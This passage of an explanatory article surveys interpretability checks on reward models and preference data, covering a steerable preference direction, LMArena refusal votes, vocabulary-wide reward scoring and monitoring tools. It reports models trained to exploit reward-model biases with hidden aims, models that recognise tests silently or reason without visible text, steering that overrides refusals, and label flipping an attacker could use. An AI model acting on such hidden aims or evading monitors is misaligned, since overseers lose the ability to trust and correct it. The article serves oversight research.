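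A bigger concern is that the adapters ruined the models' writing. The 9B model's win rate on a standard chat benchmark fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 75.7% to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same objective left the mathematics score at 77.8%. Training that leaves a model usable may therefore rely on a different mix of features.

### A direction for the model's own choices

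Researchers can also look for the direction behind a language model's own choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered a model two tasks and recorded which one it carried out. From these choices they computed a utility for each task, much as the Bradley-Terry model computes scores. They then fitted a linear direction that predicts a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of the task's text.

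| Correlation with utilities of unseen tasks | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Topics included in training | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |

The direction therefore predicts choices well beyond the texts used to build it. It also predicted choices better than a direction fitted to embeddings from a separate text model, so it probably captures more than the subject of a task. When the researchers added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the direction's scores for tasks about cheese shifted along with the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95).

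A harder test was to tell Gemma to play an evil character. Gemma's direction normally ranks harmful tasks well below harmless ones, but under the evil prompt it ranked them slightly higher. The direction from the text model did not reverse. Across all tasks, the correlation between Gemma's direction and the evil character's utilities was 0.24, which is weak but higher than the −0.15 between those utilities and Gemma's usual ones.

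Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. The model then picked the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. A random direction had no effect. In Qwen, the direction predicted choices even better, but the steering methods they tried produced no comparable change, so a direction that predicts choices accurately does not necessarily control them.

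"Preference" may also be too narrow a name for the direction. It separates true statements from false ones in both models, although its training data contained only choices between tasks. Adding it can also make Gemma carry out harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Gilg and colleagues interpret the direction as a general representation of how good something is in the current context. They cite earlier work that found an axis of "valence" and "assent" in another model, and that interpretation would fit these results about as well. They also found several perpendicular directions that track the same choices, so they claim that a preference direction exists, but not that it is unique.

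## What named axes would let overseers check

A preference direction can be useful even if several others would also work. An overseer, such as a safety team, a regulator or an outside auditor, needs a description of something it can check. Peng and colleagues explain how sparse features can provide this. Once a feature has suggested a concept, a person or a language model can mark that concept directly in the texts, and the overseer no longer needs the feature's values.

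### Four checks on preference data

The method that Movva and colleagues developed supports four checks of this kind.

| Question | Input | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a dataset reward something unwanted? | Pairs of responses, with choices | Name the features and estimate each one's effect on the choice at equal length | In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting has a win rate of −14% |
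| Do datasets conflict? | Two or more datasets, with choices | Compare the effects of similar features | HH-RLHF favours refusing harmful requests, LMArena favours answering them |
| Do the responses vary on a value? | Responses only | Name the features and stop there | PRISM's responses differ in whether they engage, Community Alignment's in the values they stress |
| Can personalisation stay within harmless features? | A few choices by one person | Fit that person's weight on one named feature and keep the rest at the average | A personal weight on paragraphs versus lists slightly improved predictions |

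In HH-RLHF, responses also did better (+7%) when they gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question. The annotators probably wanted a helpful answer where one was possible, but a reward model could learn to penalise any sign of doubt. That would fit earlier research, which found that training on HH-RLHF makes language models overconfident. The check only identifies the risk, so somebody still has to test the trained model.

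The conflict over harmful requests matters when a developer pools the two datasets. In HH-RLHF, a response that goes along with a violent or illegal request has a win rate of −14%, so the refusal wins about 57% of the time. On LMArena, a refusal wins only about 35% of the time. For refusals to win half of these pairs in a mixture, it would need more than two from HH-RLHF for every one from LMArena. This ratio is rough because the two features come from separate autoencoders and the requests differ. A reward model that takes the prompt as input might learn both rules and apply each to the kind of conversation it came from.

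A developer can check for variation cheaply, before paying for any labels, by generating a small batch of responses in each of two ways and naming the features of each batch. The developer can then buy labels only for the more varied batch. But with only 32 features, a value that varies in just a few pairs may not get its own feature. If the developer already knows which value matters, having a judge mark that value directly in the responses is safer, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did with secular and traditional answers.

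Movva and colleagues suggest confining personalisation to one feature to avoid echo chambers, because the model then can't learn a person's politics as a separate weight. This works only if the feature doesn't correlate with others. If responses in paragraphs tend to be more opinionated than lists, for example, people who like paragraphs will also get more opinions. A developer can test for this by selecting responses with and without the personal weight and comparing how the two sets score on the political features.

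### Refusals on LMArena

The most detailed case concerns the public's votes on LMArena. These are four of the features that the sparse autoencoder found there.

| Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% | 45% |
| Claims it can generate images instead of stating it can't | −3% | 9% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14% | 9% |
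| Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |

Refusal had the largest effect of any feature, and Movva and colleagues considered three of the top five features potentially unsafe. When they read examples where the refusal feature was strongest, they found that one response had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The preference for sexual content remained after they removed every pair in which a judge found an explicit refusal, so a dislike of refusals does not fully explain it.

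Those pairs made up 8.8% of the dataset, but the refusal feature is active in 16%. If the judge was right, then in at least two-fifths of the pairs where the feature is active, neither response explicitly refused. The name therefore fits the strongest cases better than the weak ones, which may be partial answers or changes of subject.

Movva and colleagues ranked the pairs by the size of the refusal feature, reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs so that the refusal counted as the winner, and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the result. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. With 1,000 votes reversed, it scored 46.2%. Its scores on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original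 model's margin of error.

This is a large gain from very few labels, since the two LMArena releases contained roughly 240,000 votes before filtering. But the new model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Reversing a vote both removes a vote for the unsafe answer and adds one against it. Deleting the same pairs instead would show how much each change contributes. An overseer should also check whether the retrained model favours needless refusals of harmless requests, since the unchanged scores are only indirect evidence about this.

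Votes on LMArena also determine a public ranking of chatbots. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the ranking with reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it wins about 66% of the time, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places.

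### Who decides that a majority preference is a fault

The −31% is a sound measurement of what voters chose. Movva and colleagues call many of these votes misaligned, but neither the feature nor the regression establishes that. The same procedure could reverse the votes against sustainability in Community Alignment, or the votes for one side of a political dispute, and the numbers would look just as clean. An attacker can also use it. When Li and colleagues reversed the labels that mattered most for safety, their larger reward model's chat score did not fall, so a routine test of chat quality would not have caught the change.

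Developers have a good reason to overrule voters when a request would harm someone else, because that person had no vote. That reason is much weaker for sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot. The refusal feature covers both kinds of request, so reversing its top 1,000 pairs applies one decision to both. A developer could instead sort the pairs by type of request, decide on each type separately, and publish each rule with the number of votes it reverses. People outside the company could then object to a specific rule, which they can't do when the developer makes the same judgement through an unexplained choice of training data.

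With reversed votes, the ranking no longer measures which chatbot the public prefers. Publishing a safety score next to the original ranking would inform readers about both safety and public preference.

### Finding flaws that nobody had pointed out

LMArena is only a partial example of discovery, because earlier research had found that training on its votes makes models less safe. Researchers used the feature to help explain this problem and to trace it to particular votes.

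A better test is whether people can find a flaw they haven't been told about. In a 2025 study, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, then asked teams of researchers who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with it. Most of the teams succeeded, but they used several methods, including sparse features and searches of the training data, so it is hard to say how much the features contributed. Their contribution matters in practice because outside auditors often have no access to training data.

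*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) provides newer evidence from a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a hidden state h into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an approximation ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it and could succeed even without the model's training data.

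The tool also helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, finding cases in which the model's hidden states represented the situation as a test although its answers never mentioned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up these findings with independent methods. This was necessary because training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, and could in principle lead the two copies to use phrases that rebuild h well but mislead a human reader.

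### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Overseers can run some checks without access to a reward model's embedding. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are words, word fragments and symbols. Llama 3 has about 128,000 and Gemma 2 about 256,000. Sorting the scores shows what each model ranks highest and lowest, including answers that nobody would have thought to test. The table compares two reward models from the same developer.

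| | Built on Gemma 2 (2B) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "love", "wonder", "hope", "joy" | "freedom", "life", "opportunity", "love" |
| Among the lowest | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs, "blacks" | Fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

In the Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, below "raping". Christian and colleagues suggest that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses that reward models learn from. Scores for matched words, such as "heterosexuals", would show how much of the effect is specific to minorities and how much occurs because any group of people is an odd answer to this question.

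They also found that "best" and "worst" are not opposite ends of one axis. When they asked for the worst thing ever, many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. Someone who named an axis "good versus bad" after only the "best" question would miss this.

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), found a bias that no inspection of the preference data could reveal. It used psychologists' word lists for agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends"). Across 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 negative versions, the pattern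 reversed. The differences were of medium size (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

The gap remained when the preference data and the training procedure were identical, so it must come from the language models underlying the reward models. The same gap appears in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama assign to the same words before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models with different sources and amounts of data, and found the gap surprisingly durable. An overseer who had examined every feature of the dataset would have found no sign of it.

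However, one-word answers are a narrow test. Movva and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the results extend to the prompts people actually write. A reward model that scores "freedom" above "love" as one-word answers may give similar scores to two full answers about family life.

### What these checks miss

Named features explain only part of the preference signal, and in HH-RLHF they explain less than half of it. An overseer could approve every feature on the HH-RLHF list without knowing what else the annotators rewarded. The analysis also leaves out questions with objectively correct answers, so overseers can't use it to check whether annotators rewarded correct mathematics or confident mistakes.

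A name may also hold only for the data that produced it. On LMArena, the strongest refusals were mostly correct. In a dataset where chatbots often refuse harmless questions, a feature with the same name could have the same −31%, and reversing those votes would make the trained model worse. A feature learned from blunt refusals also might not activate on a newer chatbot's response that explains its concerns and then helps with part of the request.

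Even a complete account of the reward model would not settle what the trained language model does. In theory, training on a reward r turns the original model's probabilities π₀ into

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the original model gives one answer 100 times as often as another, and β is 1. The rarer answer then needs a reward 4.6 points higher to become equally likely, since ln 100 ≈ 4.6. An axis with a clear positive weight in the reward head may therefore have little visible effect on the answers, while a bias in the original model can survive training that never rewarded it.

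The formula also gives only the probability of each answer, not the reason for it. A model that tries to be honest and one that tries to look honest to the reward model can give the same answers throughout training, then behave differently where nobody checks. Marks and colleagues built the model in their study to have the second kind of aim. An overseer could find exploitable errors by inspecting a reward model's axes, but would have to examine the language model itself to learn whether it exploits them.

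### How developers use such tools in late 2026

Developers have grown more modest about what these methods can do. Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders. In one, classifiers built on sparse features did not beat classifiers built on ordinary hidden states across 113 detection tasks. In the other, simple alternatives, including asking a language model, were better at detecting 500 concepts. Prompting and fine-tuning also beat sparse features at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after results like these. In December 2025, Smith and co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems on which it could measure progress.

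*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that should produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate hidden states into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

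Still, the need for such monitors is growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. For now, a named axis or a written description of a hidden state is best treated as a lead to check by other means.

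### A minimum report for a named axis

Researchers who publish a named axis could make that follow-up much easier by reporting all four test results for it on the same data. Movva and colleagues ran some version of each test, but they retrained the autoencoder only on HH-RLHF and reversed votes only on LMArena. The last column of this proposal shows what their paper establishes for the refusal feature.

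| Test | What to report | Comparison needed | Refusal feature on LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How well a judge, given only the description, predicts positions on new examples from the whole range | A second, unrelated judge, and the description of another axis | Significant on active pairs, with one judge |
| Unseen choices | Accuracy on new prompts and new people, with length held fixed | A random axis or, for a personal axis, another person's | Refusals lose about 65% of the time at equal length |
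| Retraining | How often the axis returns from a new random start and from other data | The match between unrelated axes | Not tested on this dataset |
| Intervention | The change in the named quality, and the side effects | A random direction, or the same number of random pairs | Safety rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with other scores unchanged |

Alongside the table, the report should state which data and embeddings the axis comes from, what singled it out from its rotations, and whether it describes how responses differ, what people prefer on average, or how people disagree. It should also give the share of predictable choices that all the named axes together leave unexplained. If a decision depends on the zero point, as in Community Notes, the report has to explain how that point was set. It should list approval by the people described separately, because people can endorse a description that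 doesn't improve predictions of their choices.

How good the results need to be depends on the use. If a developer uses an axis to relabel data, it needs high fidelity among the pairs it selects, but it can miss others. A monitor for harmful advice also has to avoid misses, so its report needs to include the share of new examples of harmful advice that the axis fails to flag.
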